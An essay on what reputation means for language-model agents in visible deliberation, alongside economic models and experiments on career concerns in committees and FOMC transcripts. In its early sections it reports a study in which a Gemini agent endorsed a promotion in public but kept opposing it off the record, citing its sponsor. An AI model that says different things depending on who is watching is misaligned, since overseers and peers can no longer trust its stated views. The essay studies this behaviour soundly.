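# What plays the role of reputation for language-model agents in visible deliberation

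## Reputation, audiences and language-model agents

Reputation is what an audience believes about someone's ability or character, where those beliefs affect how others later treat that person. It is one reason people speak differently in an open meeting than in private. Software agents built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) now take part in discussions too. Developers have them debate answers with each other and act for people or organisations, and what they write also changes depending on who can read it. Most have no career and no standing beyond the conversation, so it is unclear how much of what social scientists know about reputation applies to them.

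A junior member of a promotion committee might think, and say, that a candidate has not yet shown sustained work at the higher level. A senior colleague who once backed the junior member's own promotion might then speak up for the candidate. Nobody would be puzzled if the junior member voted yes and later told a friend in private that the evidence was never good enough.

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) put two agents in much the same position. Both ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers instructed one to act as a committee member who owed an earlier advancement to a sponsor, and the other as a senior member sponsoring the candidate. In each of five rounds, the first agent answered once in public, where the other agent would read it, and once off the record, after being assured that the other agent never would.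 In round one, it opposed the promotion in both answers. From round two on, it supported the promotion in public but still opposed it off the record. By the last round, the agent wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

The scenario has no single right answer, so nobody can say that the agent gave up a correct objection. It gave up, in public, an objection that it went on producing when the other agent could not see it. (The researchers picked this run because it was a clear case. Some other models hardly split at all.)

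On the page, the agent's case looks almost the same as the committee member's, but the junior member goes home still holding a private opinion, whereas the agent carried only the public transcript from round to round. The researchers kept its off-the-record answers out of its later input. In round five, that input included its own votes for promotion but none of its four earlier private objections, and it came up with the objection afresh.

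### What people protect in front of an audience

The junior member had several things to protect, including a career and status. Career concerns are the motive to appear able or unbiased because future jobs, pay or influence depend on it, and economists have built formal models of their effects. Status is rank within a group and the deference that comes with it. Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, a review of the psychological literature, report that subordinates ingratiate themselves with supervisors more than supervisors do with subordinates, because supervisors have more to give. Status also affects how much consideration a person receives. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), relays a cynical British civil servant's doctrine that when the public interest requires removing someone from a post, nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings,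 but a Permanent Secretary's feelings are a principal element in the situation.

Face is the image of oneself that a person claims and others uphold in a particular encounter. Goffman set out the idea in his 1955 essay "On Face-Work". He argued that in any contact with others, people take a line, whether or not they mean to, through words and gestures that convey their view of the situation and of everyone in it, especially themselves. Face is the positive value they can claim through that line. It is "only on loan" from society, which withdraws it from those who fail to live up to it. Participants mostly accept one another's lines, but Goffman noted that this acceptance tends to rest on lip service to judgements they do not really share. A committee can therefore reach an agreement that several of its members would disown in private.

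Face and reputation overlap, but a person can have face in an encounter with hardly any reputation at stake. Goffman observed that people who will never meet the others again are free to make high claims for themselves that the future will discredit.

Leary and Kowalski draw a related distinction between wanting to make a good impression for what it brings (approval, help, a raise) and wanting to make one for the sake of self-esteem or of becoming a certain sort of person. Decent evidence supports this distinction. People often care how others see them even when it won't affect any outcome, now or later. And people who have failed in front of one person often present themselves more favourably to somebody else who doesn't know about the failure. The second person has no bad opinion to correct, so they are probably not trying to repair their reputation, and Leary and Kowalski suggest that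 they are repairing their own self-esteem. The two aims can even conflict, as when someone plays dumb to please a date and loses self-respect.

Much of this happens without any conscious aim. Employees may tuck in their shirts on the way into the boss's office without noticing, and habits that people learn under social pressure can carry over into settings where nobody is watching. This may be the part of the psychology most useful for AI, because a habit requires only past learning, whereas standing that brings later benefits requires a future, and enjoying esteem in the moment requires the ability to feel. Image management is therefore a deliberately broad term here. It means any systematic change in what a speaker says that depends on how it will look to an audience, whatever the cause, so it covers both the junior member and the Gemini agent.

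### The four parts of a reputation

Reputation in the strict sense, the kind that pays off later, has four parts:

1. a bearer who persists, so that the party who acts today is the one who meets the consequences;
2. an audience that is unsure what the bearer is like;
3. conduct that tells the audience something about the bearer;
4. a benefit to the bearer when the audience thinks well of it.

Reputational pressure should weaken if any one of its conditions is removed. A committee member on the last day before retirement has little left to gain from the others' good opinion. Colleagues who have worked together for thirty years formed their opinions of each other long ago. In a secret ballot, nobody can see who voted which way. A seller who can open a new account tomorrow has no lasting reputation to lose.

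Economists have looked hardest at the seller's case. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital that attracts future business. A record in their model has a level F (how favourable it is) and a maturity M (how much evidence stands behind it), and a function v(F, M) gives the volume of activity that customers entrust to its holder. More of either attracts at least as much business. At each point the holder can serve customers honestly or cash in, which means taking a share of the value in its hands and starting again from a worse position. In simplified form, honesty pays when

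V − V₀ + κ > G,

where V is the value of carrying on with the present record, V₀ the value of the position after misconduct, κ the direct cost of getting back into business, and G the immediate gain from cheating. If a new identity is cheap and a good record is quick to rebuild, the left side shrinks and reputation stops keeping anyone honest. A better record also brings in more business to steal from, so it raises G along with V. A good name is therefore a temptation as well as a restraint.

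### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The numbers that define the function are its weights. Training sets the weights, and conversations don't ordinarily change them. Everything specific to a conversation is in the context: the instructions at the top (the system prompt), the messages so far and the results of any tools. An agent is a model inside a loop of software, often called a harness, that feeds it messages and carries out the actions it outputs. The context is usually lost when a session ends, so the next session starts with the same weights but no record of the previous one.

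Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, including text in which people defer to their bosses. Post-training then adjusts the weights towards useful behaviour. In some post-training, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In other post-training, a program gives the reward automatically, for example by checking that a sum is right or that code passes its tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Post-training also matters for questions about audiences because it is the first stage in which a rater or a program scores the model's own answers and the weights change in response.

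Pre-training and post-training together produce a persona, the character a model speaks as. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The prompt can still call up others. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a persona that barely shows under the default prompt may appear strongly when the instructions ask for it. A few lines of text can therefore turn an assistant into a committee member with a sponsor.

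*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the underlying characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends. By that definition, a committee member who is deferential in the meeting and blunt outside it can be one persona, provided the underlying values stay the same. A difference between public and private answers therefore does not prove that the character has changed.

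### Which parts an ordinary agent lacks

The Gemini agent had an audience, and its conduct was informative because the other agent's next message depended on what it read. But the Gemini agent's reputation had no lasting bearer and brought no benefit. The instructions described both only for a character. There was no sponsor outside the text and no next promotion, and after the fifth round nothing remained that the committee's good opinion could help.

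It is hard to say what would bear a language-model agent's reputation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider the candidates while asking a different question, which entity would have the mind if language models have minds. The hardware is a poor candidate, since one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California while a single chip handles many conversations at once. They favour the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, though they also take seriously two views that involve the persona. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory thread, which allows the model to change halfway through.

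Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks even this view is too generous. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and the lasting speaker is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on stored results of its earlier processing. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to that earlier processing. This seems a good answer for a single conversation, but the links end when the conversation does, and a career has to last longer.

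A model lasts beyond any one conversation and has a reputation, since users compare models and switch. But the company that sells the model gets the benefit of a good reputation, and that reputation affects how the model behaves in later conversations only if the company changes the weights or the instructions. Any influence on what an agent says therefore comes through the company's choices, and the agent in the conversation has no future benefit of its own to expect.

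Some developers are trying to supply the missing parts. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, provides registries for agents' identities and track records. *AgentReputation* (2026) calls the lack of reputation mechanisms for decentralised agents a critical gap and proposes a system for agents that write and review software. These systems have the same obvious weakness as in the seller's case. Gatta and colleagues point out that whoever controls an agent on an open network may be able to drop a spoiled identity and register a new one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats evasion by cloning as the most important issue and suggests non-transferable identities, so that an agent's record stays attached to it.

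Even a long-running agent may not keep the character its reputation is based on. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose software kept the conversation history but failed to reload the persona into the system prompt. With the persona in place, there were no failures in 46 trials. Without it, a single automated check-in message could lead an agent to identify itself as the underlying harness, sometimes while it otherwise chatted normally. After conversation had recovered, 1 of 18 such agents still spoke as the persona, compared with 17 of 17 controls. The history still contained the persona's past, so an agent's record can outlast the character that earned it.

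### Who reads the deliberation

Visible deliberation is reasoning or discussion that someone other than the speaker can read. For agents it takes three forms.

Visible deliberation is most like a meeting when agents send messages to their peers. In multi-agent debate, agents exchange answers over several rounds. Each agent responds to the others' messages and can argue back, agree or revise its own answer while the discussion is still going on.

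A model often works through a problem in text before it answers, and this text is called its chain of thought or reasoning trace. Developers and monitoring programs may read it to check on the agent, even though it may not be written for anyone, much as a supervisor might look over a trainee's shoulder while the trainee works on paper. These overseers can stop the agent or score its work, which a peer in a debate usually cannot do.

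People read transcripts and logs later, as they do the minutes of a meeting. An auditor who reads a log the following month cannot affect an agent whose session is over, though the auditor's verdict may influence how developers train the next model. The prospect of later readers commonly makes human committee members cautious, but it matters for an ordinary agent only if training or instructions have made the agent's output sensitive to it.

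Privacy also comes in degrees. In the promotion case, the off-the-record answers were hidden only from the other agent, and the researchers read all of them. Leary and Kowalski's notion of publicity fits this better than a division into public and private, because it combines the chance that someone will observe the behaviour with the number of people who might see or hear of it.

### What counts as a motive

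When we say that the junior member gave way for the sake of a career, we attribute a motive. For an agent, "motive" can mean simply what the behaviour depends on. If researchers remove the sponsor from the instructions, change nothing else, and find that the agent now keeps its objection in public, then its deference depended on the sponsor. Calling this a motive does not imply that the agent feels gratitude, fear or anything else.

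Goffman showed this restraint in studying people. He compared the rules of face-saving to traffic rules, which an observer can learn without learning where anyone is going or why people obey. Pride, honour, attachment to a self-image and the wish to keep power over others can all lead to the same conduct. Chalmers's terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" allow similar caution about language models, because they leave open whether a system has real beliefs and desires. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues likewise use "strategic" to describe patterns in output, and do not treat the off-the-record answers as a direct report of what the model believes.

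The agent's remark about honouring its sponsor should be treated the same way. The model produced it from the same instructions as the rest of its text, so it can't be taken as a confession, even though it reads like one. Testing whether the sponsor really influenced the public answer requires removing the sponsor and seeing whether the answer changes.

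## How career concerns change what people say in open meetings

Economists also analyze the junior committee member's problem by changing one thing at a time, but in theoretical models. They specify what a speaker knows, what the audience can see and what the speaker gains from a good reputation, then work out which statement benefits the speaker most.

### From evidence to statement to reputation

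Suppose a town hires an engineer to say whether an old dam is sound (state A) or needs repair (state B). Beforehand, everyone puts the probability of A at 0.6. Half of all engineers are able and always see the true state. The other half are inept, and their evidence is no better than a coin flip. Neither the engineer nor the town knows which kind she is. She cares only about her reputation, the probability the town assigns to her being able, which starts at 0.5.

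Assume first that the town expects honest reports and will never find out the truth about the dam. An able engineer reports A with probability 0.6, and an inept one with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the town's new opinion of her:

- after a report of A, (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.545
- after a report of B, (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.444

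Reporting A looks better simply because A is more often true, so able engineers report it more often.

Now suppose her evidence points to B. An engineer's evidence is right three times in four on average, so she should think it two-thirds likely that the dam needs repair. But her reputation will be 0.545 if she calls the dam sound and 0.444 if she honestly says it needs repair, so she calls it sound.

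The town can work this out too. If every engineer reports A whatever the evidence, the town learns nothing from the reports and each engineer's reputation stays at 0.5, so engineers as a group gain nothing by lying. But no engineer gains by going back to honesty alone, because as long as the town takes a report of B as a sign of evidence for B, reporting B lowers her reputation to 0.444. The town gets advice that is right 60% of the time instead of 75%, and never learns which engineers are good.

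The lie raises her reputation by 0.10 but cuts the chance that her advice is right from two thirds to one third. If she also cares about the dam, she will lie only when changing the town's view of her from certainly inept to certainly able is worth more than about 3.3 times as much to her as giving the right advice.

Next, suppose inspectors drain the reservoir a year later and publish the truth. An able engineer is never wrong, so a wrong report takes her reputation to 0, while a correct one takes it to 0.667. If her evidence favors B, her expected reputation is 2/3 × 0.667 = 0.444 from reporting B and 1/3 × 0.667 = 0.222 from reporting A, so she does better by reporting honestly. With these numbers, a 31% chance of an inspection is enough to keep her honest.

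### Showing the action and showing the consequence

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes transparency about an agent's action (here, the engineer's report) from transparency about its consequence (whether the report turned out to be right). If the town sees the report but never learns the truth, the engineer has an incentive to say what an able engineer would probably say. Prat shows that when the consequence is more likely to become known, an employer can observe more of the action without causing harmful conformity, because the fear of failure discourages agents from conforming.

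Prat's main result is that watching experts' actions can make them stop acting honestly, even when the truth always comes out. In his example, adapted to the dam, the dam is equally likely to be sound or to need repair. An able engineer always spots a dam that needs repair, but on a sound dam her evidence is as random as an inept engineer's. If the town expects honesty, a correct call for repair raises her reputation to 2/3, and missing a real defect lowers it to 0. If the dam is sound, her reputation stays at 1/2 whatever she says, because able and inept engineers are equally likely to raise a false alarm. Calling for repair is therefore never worse for her reputation and sometimes better, so every engineer calls for repair, whatever her evidence.

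The engineers here conform to what an able engineer would be more likely to say. They aren't following the popular view, since neither state was considered more likely at the outset.

If the client could see only whether the advice was right, and not what it was, the adviser could improve her reputation only by being right. She would therefore follow her evidence, and would be right 5/8 of the time instead of 1/2. It is hard to hide advice from the person who receives it, but investors in a fund can easily see its returns without seeing its holdings. Prat notes some evidence that pension funds, whose clients discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. This fits the theory, though the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

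Hiding the expert's action from the employer helps only when one signal is much better news about the expert's ability than the other. Otherwise experts behave the same whether or not the employer watches, and the employer learns more about them by watching. Even when secrecy helps, the employer has to commit in advance not to look, because looking always reveals something once the expert has acted. The employer is most tempted to look in the cases where this commitment helps most.

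Prat's model has a single expert who does not know her own ability, and her payoff is the employer's belief about it. The employer cannot write a long-term contract that pays for results. If the expert has some idea of her ability, she has less reason to conform, but Prat reports that the main findings still hold.

Audiences also differ in how much they know about a speaker's interests. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, model a panel of named experts, each with a leaning such as a tie to industry. The experts file sealed reports, and the truth later comes out. After the reports are in, an auditor publishes nothing about the leanings, names each expert's leaning, or gives only the number of experts leaning each way. In a large panel where hardly anyone reports against their leaning, the reputational reward for doing so is four times as large when the auditor publishes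 nothing as when it names each expert's leaning, and five times as large when it gives only the numbers.

Naming the experts who have industry ties does worst because it gives them an excuse. An audience that knows about an expert's tie attributes a pro-industry report to it and barely lowers its opinion of the expert's ability. Publishing only the number of experts with ties removes that excuse and still gives outsiders all the information they need to interpret the panel as a whole. The ratio is a theoretical result about one special case of the model, and it depends on the experts not knowing the count before they report. Still, it shows that giving an audience more information about a speaker can weaken the speaker's reason to be honest.

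### Secret votes and voting rules

The engineer is solely responsible for her advice. When a committee decides, an outsider who sees only the final decision has to guess what each member contributed, and that guess depends on the voting rule.

Suppose a committee of five votes in secret and needs four votes to adopt a reform. If the reform passes, the public knows that at least four members supported it, and can blame nearly all of them if it goes wrong. If the committee rejects it, as few as two members may have voted no, so it is hard to blame anyone in particular, and voting no is safer. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, finds that under such a rule, members who care about their careers vote against reform more often when votes are secret. The rule already favours the status quo, and secrecy makes the committee more conservative, so it accepts more reforms when the public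 can see individual votes.

This result is compatible with Prat's, in which hiding the action restored honesty. Secrecy about an individual's actions keeps people honest only if the results can still be traced to that individual. Prat's agent bears the whole consequence even when nobody can see the action. Levy's committee members share the consequence, and a secret ballot lets each of them hide behind the others.

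Levy finds that a secret procedure with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than an open one, so she doesn't conclude that votes should always be public. In her model, the truth eventually becomes known, and secrecy pulls members towards the conventional decision only when their private information is weakly related. When it is strongly related, so that competent people tend to see the same thing, secrecy pulls members towards the unconventional decision instead.

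### The united front

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) studies a committee of this second kind. Competent members all see the truth and therefore agree, while the other members receive random evidence. No member knows whether they are competent, and the audience never learns whether the decision was right. The members must choose between a project and the status quo. Before they see any evidence, the project is expected to make a loss, so a committee of two should approve it only if both members have favourable evidence.

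Suppose half of all experts are competent. Each of the two members would have a reputation of 0.6 if the audience could see that they had the same evidence, but 0.33 if it could see that they disagreed, because at least one of them must be incompetent and nobody can tell which. A visible split hurts even the member who was right, so after the decision both members claim to have supported it all along.

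An audience that understands this ignores the claims and judges by the decision. Approval suggests that both members had favourable evidence, which gives each a reputation of 0.6. Rejection could mean that they agreed or disagreed, which gives each a reputation of only 0.455. Bold decisions therefore make committees look competent, and members with conflicting evidence are tempted to approve a project they expect to lose money.

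Visser and Swank work out when they give in. With an expected loss L on the project when evidence conflicts, the temptation wins if

λ > L / (0.600 − 0.455) ≈ 6.9 L,

where λ is the value a member puts on moving from certainly incompetent to certainly competent in the audience's eyes. Even then, the committee approves fewer than half of the cases with conflicting evidence. If it approved more, approval would no longer suggest agreement and the reputational gain would disappear.

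Two members may differ in how much they care about reputation. If both must agree to the project, the member who cares less about reputation can block it, which protects the public as long as both share their evidence truthfully. If they can distort their evidence, the member who cares more about reputation will exaggerate the case for approval to persuade the other.

Visser and Swank connect this with the psychologist Irving Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The CIA officials who had developed the plan described it too favorably to President Kennedy's advisers. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, held back his objections because he feared others would find it presumptuous for a college professor to contradict the heads of major institutions. The model explains the CIA officials' exaggeration fairly well, but it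 explains Schlesinger's silence less well, since he seems to have worried more about his rank than about looking incompetent. Visser and Swank acknowledge that the case also violates one of the model's assumptions, because everyone knew within days that the invasion had failed.

### Reputation among peers

People outside a committee may see only its decision, but the members hear one another's arguments. In a later paper, *Committees as Active Audiences*, Swank and Visser (2018) call what fellow members believe about a person's ability internal reputation, and what outsiders believe external reputation. One can rise while the other falls. If two members both have unfavourable evidence and reject a project, each learns that the other agrees, and so thinks better of the other's ability. Outsiders can't tell whether the members agreed, and think worse of both.

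Colleagues can check a speaker even when the truth never comes out, by comparing what she says with what they have seen themselves. In a variation on the earlier example, the engineer with evidence for B reports at the same time as other engineers, who are drawn from the same mix of able and inept and report honestly. The audience judges her by comparing her report with theirs.

| What the audience can compare her report with | Her expected reputation from reporting B | Her expected reputation from reporting A |
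|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| One colleague's report | 0.444 | 0.492 |
| Two colleagues' reports | 0.444 | 0.442 |
| The true state | 0.444 | 0.222 |

Comparing her report with one colleague's reduces her temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it. Two colleagues are just enough to make her report honestly, and a very large number would be as good as an inspection, because the majority of a large honest group is almost certainly right. The colleagues must be honest themselves, since the comparison is uninformative if they all report A regardless.

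Swank and Visser also find, more generally, that when one state is considerably more likely beforehand, concern for internal reputation can lead members to say what everyone expects instead of what they have found. Larger committees stay honest over a wider range, but the range still has a limit. If the prior probability of A had been above 0.75, even an engineer with evidence for B would have thought A more likely, and she would have reported A to a committee of any size. This would not hurt a client with no other adviser, since A would be the best guess anyway, but a committee would lose evidence that might have changed its mind when combined with the others'.

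Internal reputation also affects how much work people do before the meeting. Members who care only about the decision are tempted to leave the reading to somebody else. In Swank and Visser's numerical illustration, they put in 0.28 units of effort when 0.365 would be best for the pair. Members who want their peers' respect work harder, especially if they expect the others to be well prepared, because agreeing with a well-informed colleague is better evidence of ability. But if everyone expects the others to arrive unprepared, everyone may do so. As the committee grows, internal reputation becomes a stronger motive, since there are more people to compare each member with, and external reputation becomes a weaker one, since one member's view hardly affects the decision that outsiders see.

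These results concern a reputation for ability. The committee members in Swank and Visser's model all want the same thing from the project and judge one another only on how well informed they are. Unlike the junior member of the promotion committee, they don't owe favours to a sponsor.

### Meetings before the meeting

If visible disagreement hurts every member, they have a reason to settle their differences in private beforehand. Swank and Visser (2007) examine what happens when the public insists on seeing the whole discussion in *Is transparency to no avail?*

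In the model, good and bad outcomes for the project are equally likely beforehand, so each member of an open meeting has the best chance of matching the competent colleagues by being honest. Members therefore share their evidence and take the decision that is best for the public. But they would all do better still by meeting privately first to compare notes and then staging a unanimous discussion for the record, in which case the public would see no real deliberation.

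The lunch can also change the decision. It has no formal voting rule, so the outcome may depend on seniority, rhetoric or who can make trouble for others later. Since a united vote for the project makes everyone look more competent, any distortion tends to favour approval.

The public meeting still limits what members can agree over lunch, because one of them can depart from the agreement there. The member who cares least about reputation is most likely to do this. Speaking up in the discussion is more effective than voting against the project, because a lone no vote changes nothing unless the rule requires unanimity. A dissenting speech reveals the disagreement before the vote, so the others have less of a united front to protect and may be willing to drop a bad project. Boycotting the lunch is riskier, because the absent member doesn't know what the others found, and staying away can even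 make the others more inclined to approve.

Swank and Visser then relax two assumptions. If the truth comes out soon enough to affect reputations, members want to be right more than they want to agree. A pre-meeting still helps each of them make a better forecast, but conflicts over the decision make it harder to organise. The engineer knew no more about her ability than the town did, but if members know how able they are, they may posture in an open meeting to seem abler. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, predict that nobody will admit to low ability when the audience is watching.

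### Pressures that need no future payoff

All the models so far assume that the audience is unsure how able the speaker is and that the speaker gains from its good opinion. Much of the restraint in ordinary meetings doesn't depend on either condition. A member who retires tomorrow may still let a colleague's mistake pass rather than embarrass him in front of the others, because people protect others' public image as well as their own.

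Pressure to save face, unlike career pressure, should persist when a speaker is about to retire or the audience has already made up its mind about her. It should also ease when the people concerned leave the room, whereas career pressure should continue.

Other people's answers also influence what people say. In 1955, the American psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of this influence. Under normative influence, people conform to meet others' expectations and be accepted, while under informational influence they take what others say as evidence about what is true. Deutsch and Gerard asked people to judge the lengths of lines while others unanimously gave wrong answers. People conformed less when they answered anonymously, but they did not stop conforming, which suggests that both kinds of influence affected their answers.

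An engineer starts out giving A a probability of 0.6, then lowers it to one third after seeing evidence for B. If a colleague whom she trusts to be honest then reports A, that report cancels out her evidence and her estimate returns to 0.6. An honest person would now switch to A, but someone giving in could say the same words, so an onlooker can't tell whether she has learned something or given in.

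A private answer afterwards can help distinguish them. If she still says A when nobody else will know, the colleague probably persuaded her. If she goes back to B, she was complying. In *Group Decision Making with Balanced Procedures*, Boyer-Kassem and Imbert similarly distinguish conformity that changes people's beliefs from conformity that changes only their behaviour. They report that psychologists have found both experts and laypeople publicly endorsing views they privately reject, even when no one could retaliate, and that the effects are often large.

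The order of speaking matters for both kinds of influence. Visser and Swank had their members speak simultaneously, partly to rule out herding, in which later speakers copy earlier ones to avoid visible disagreement. In most real meetings someone speaks first, and later speakers may be learning from that person, protecting their reputations or just being polite.

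## What experiments and central-bank records show about open deliberation

The records of real committees rarely show how able the members were or what each member privately knew, so it is hard to tell whether anyone held back. Economists have avoided this problem in laboratory experiments by assigning participants their ability and private evidence, then paying them based on their reputations.

### Two jars and an observer

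For *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes had 132 students in Zurich play 20 rounds of a guessing game in groups of two voters and one observer. In each round a coin toss picked a blue jar or a red jar, and the voters had to guess which. A quarter of the voters were well informed and received a ball of the jar's colour. The rest received a ball drawn at random from the jar, which held 11 balls of its own colour and 9 of the other, so their evidence was right 55% of the time. Unlike the engineer with the dam, voters knew whether they were well informed.

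The two voters first sent each other a message naming a colour or declining to name one. They then chatted freely for about 90 seconds and voted. The group's answer was blue unless both voted red, so blue worked like a status quo.

After the vote, the observer learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. This estimate served as a voter's reputation and set the voter's pay, at two points for each percentage point. An estimate of 50% earned the voter 100 points, worth 15 Swiss francs if that round counted. Voters earned nothing for identifying the jar correctly. Observers earned more when their estimates were accurate.

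The pay rule was the same in every session, but the observer's view of the voters was not.

| What the observer saw | Wrong answers, blue jar | Wrong answers, red jar | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: the group's decision | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Mild transparency: the decision and each vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| Full transparency: the decision, the votes and the whole discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

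Full transparency lowered the overall total by only six percentage points, and each of the two totals has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain much of that gap, though not the gap for red jars. Observed committees found it hard to leave the status quo because doing so took two votes. An employer who mainly fears leaving the status quo wrongly might even prefer observed committees.

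The trouble came from voters with poor evidence. Suppose one of them holds a blue ball, and her partner reports a red one and claims to be well informed. Voters in this position always switched to red under secrecy, but only 47% of the time when the observer could read the discussion. A well-informed voter never has a reason to change her mind, so switching reveals that a voter's evidence was poor. When the jar was red and a well-informed voter sat with a partner holding a blue ball, secret committees never got the answer wrong, while fully transparent ones got it wrong 45% of the time.

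Voters also concealed how little they knew. Under secrecy, 92% told their partner how good their evidence was, almost always truthfully. Under full transparency, only half said how good their evidence was, and four in five of those claimed to be well informed.

Even so, the voters were more honest than the theory predicts. Three quarters of them were poorly informed, so if those voters had claimed expertise as freely as the others, three quarters of such claims would have been false. In fact, 51% were. Nearly everyone who admitted to poor evidence was telling the truth, and observers rated them lower for admitting it. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that some people dislike lying, though some voters may also have wanted the group to get the right answer. Inexperience may explain part of this honesty, since the share of voters under full transparency who admitted to poor evidence fell from 13%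 in the first ten rounds to 7% in the last ten.

Under mild transparency, well-informed voters misreported the colour of their ball 19% of the time, which they never did under secrecy. This was the most surprising result, because voters could still talk in private and the theory predicted that mild transparency would work as well as secrecy. Observers could not hear the discussion, but they judged each voter by that voter's own vote. Misleading a partner therefore did not hurt a well-informed voter's reputation, and a partner who voted wrongly made the well-informed voter look better by comparison.

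Every voter's payment in this experiment depended on the observer's opinion. The experiment therefore tested the effect of visibility only on people who had a stake in their reputation.

### What committees tell their evaluators

Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, varied the stake itself. They tested the Visser and Swank model, in which committees approve doubtful projects because approval makes the members look as if they agreed. In a Rotterdam laboratory, committees of two decided whether to take on a project that, before any evidence arrived, was equally likely to earn 110 points or lose 120. Two thirds of members received evidence that was always right and the rest received random evidence, but nobody knew which kind they had.

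The members compared their evidence in a private chat and voted. Four evaluators then estimated how likely each member was to have had good evidence, without learning how the project would have turned out. In some sessions the evaluators saw only the decision, while in others they also saw each member's stated confidence in it, on a five-step scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". Some members earned only what the project earned, while others were also paid based on the evaluators' average estimate.

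When the evaluators' estimates affected members' pay, members declared themselves "very confident" 71% of the time, compared with 28% when they did not. Members lied to each other about their evidence in fewer than 1% of cases, so they kept the exaggeration for outsiders. The evaluators partly allowed for it. Claiming to be "very confident" rather than expressing doubt raised their estimate by 33 points when members had nothing to gain and by 22 points when they did, so members still benefited from claiming confidence.

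The committees' decisions did not fit the model. It predicts that committees with conflicting evidence will always reject the project when no reputation is at stake, and will approve it about a third of the time when reputation is at stake. In the laboratory, committees approved it about equally often either way, so there is no sign that concern for reputation changed their decisions, though it clearly changed how members described them. Committees with no reputation to protect approved the project more often than they should have, perhaps because some members enjoyed the gamble.

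The jump from 28% to 71% also combines the effect of earning money from a good impression with the effect of knowing that somebody is forming one. This is because Renes and Visser wanted the members without a reputational stake to behave as if no evaluators existed, so they left evaluators out of those members' instructions and ran the evaluators' sessions a few days later. Neither experiment tested people speaking to an audience whose opinion had no consequences for them. This omission matters for AI because that is the human case closest to an agent with no career.

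### The transcripts in the archive

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 seats belong to the seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts of the tapes had been kept in an archive. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

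This gave researchers a natural experiment. They could use the transcripts to compare how members talked when they thought no outsider would ever read their words with how the same members talked after learning that outsiders would. The change surprised nearly all the members and had nothing to do with how well their discussions were going.

Formal votes on the committee are close to unanimous, so Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked at disagreement in the discussion instead. Their data came from Meade, who had read the transcripts and recorded whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Across 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, members voiced less dissent after the revelation, which Meade and Stasavage took as evidence of conformity.

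A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because the economy also changed, and members may just have had less to disagree about. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares members with each other. Outsiders know least about newcomers' ability, so if career concerns influence members, newcomers should react most to publicity. The paper counts each member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve and uses software to sort what members said into topics.

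They also treated the two main parts of a meeting separately. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond, with less chance to prepare.

In the first part, newcomers came with more data after 1993. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience, they increased their use of numbers by about half the earlier average and covered a wider range of topics. In the second part, relative to the same colleagues, their statements fell by a third of the earlier average and their questions by half. They also kept to fewer topics and sounded more like everyone else. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had once remarked that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more mildly. The pattern disappeared when Hansen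 and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, so it was probably not an older trend.

The evidence on dissent is weaker than that on preparation and questions. Newcomers became slightly more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, by a measure based on the topics members chose. But the difference was not statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used the dissents recorded from the transcripts.

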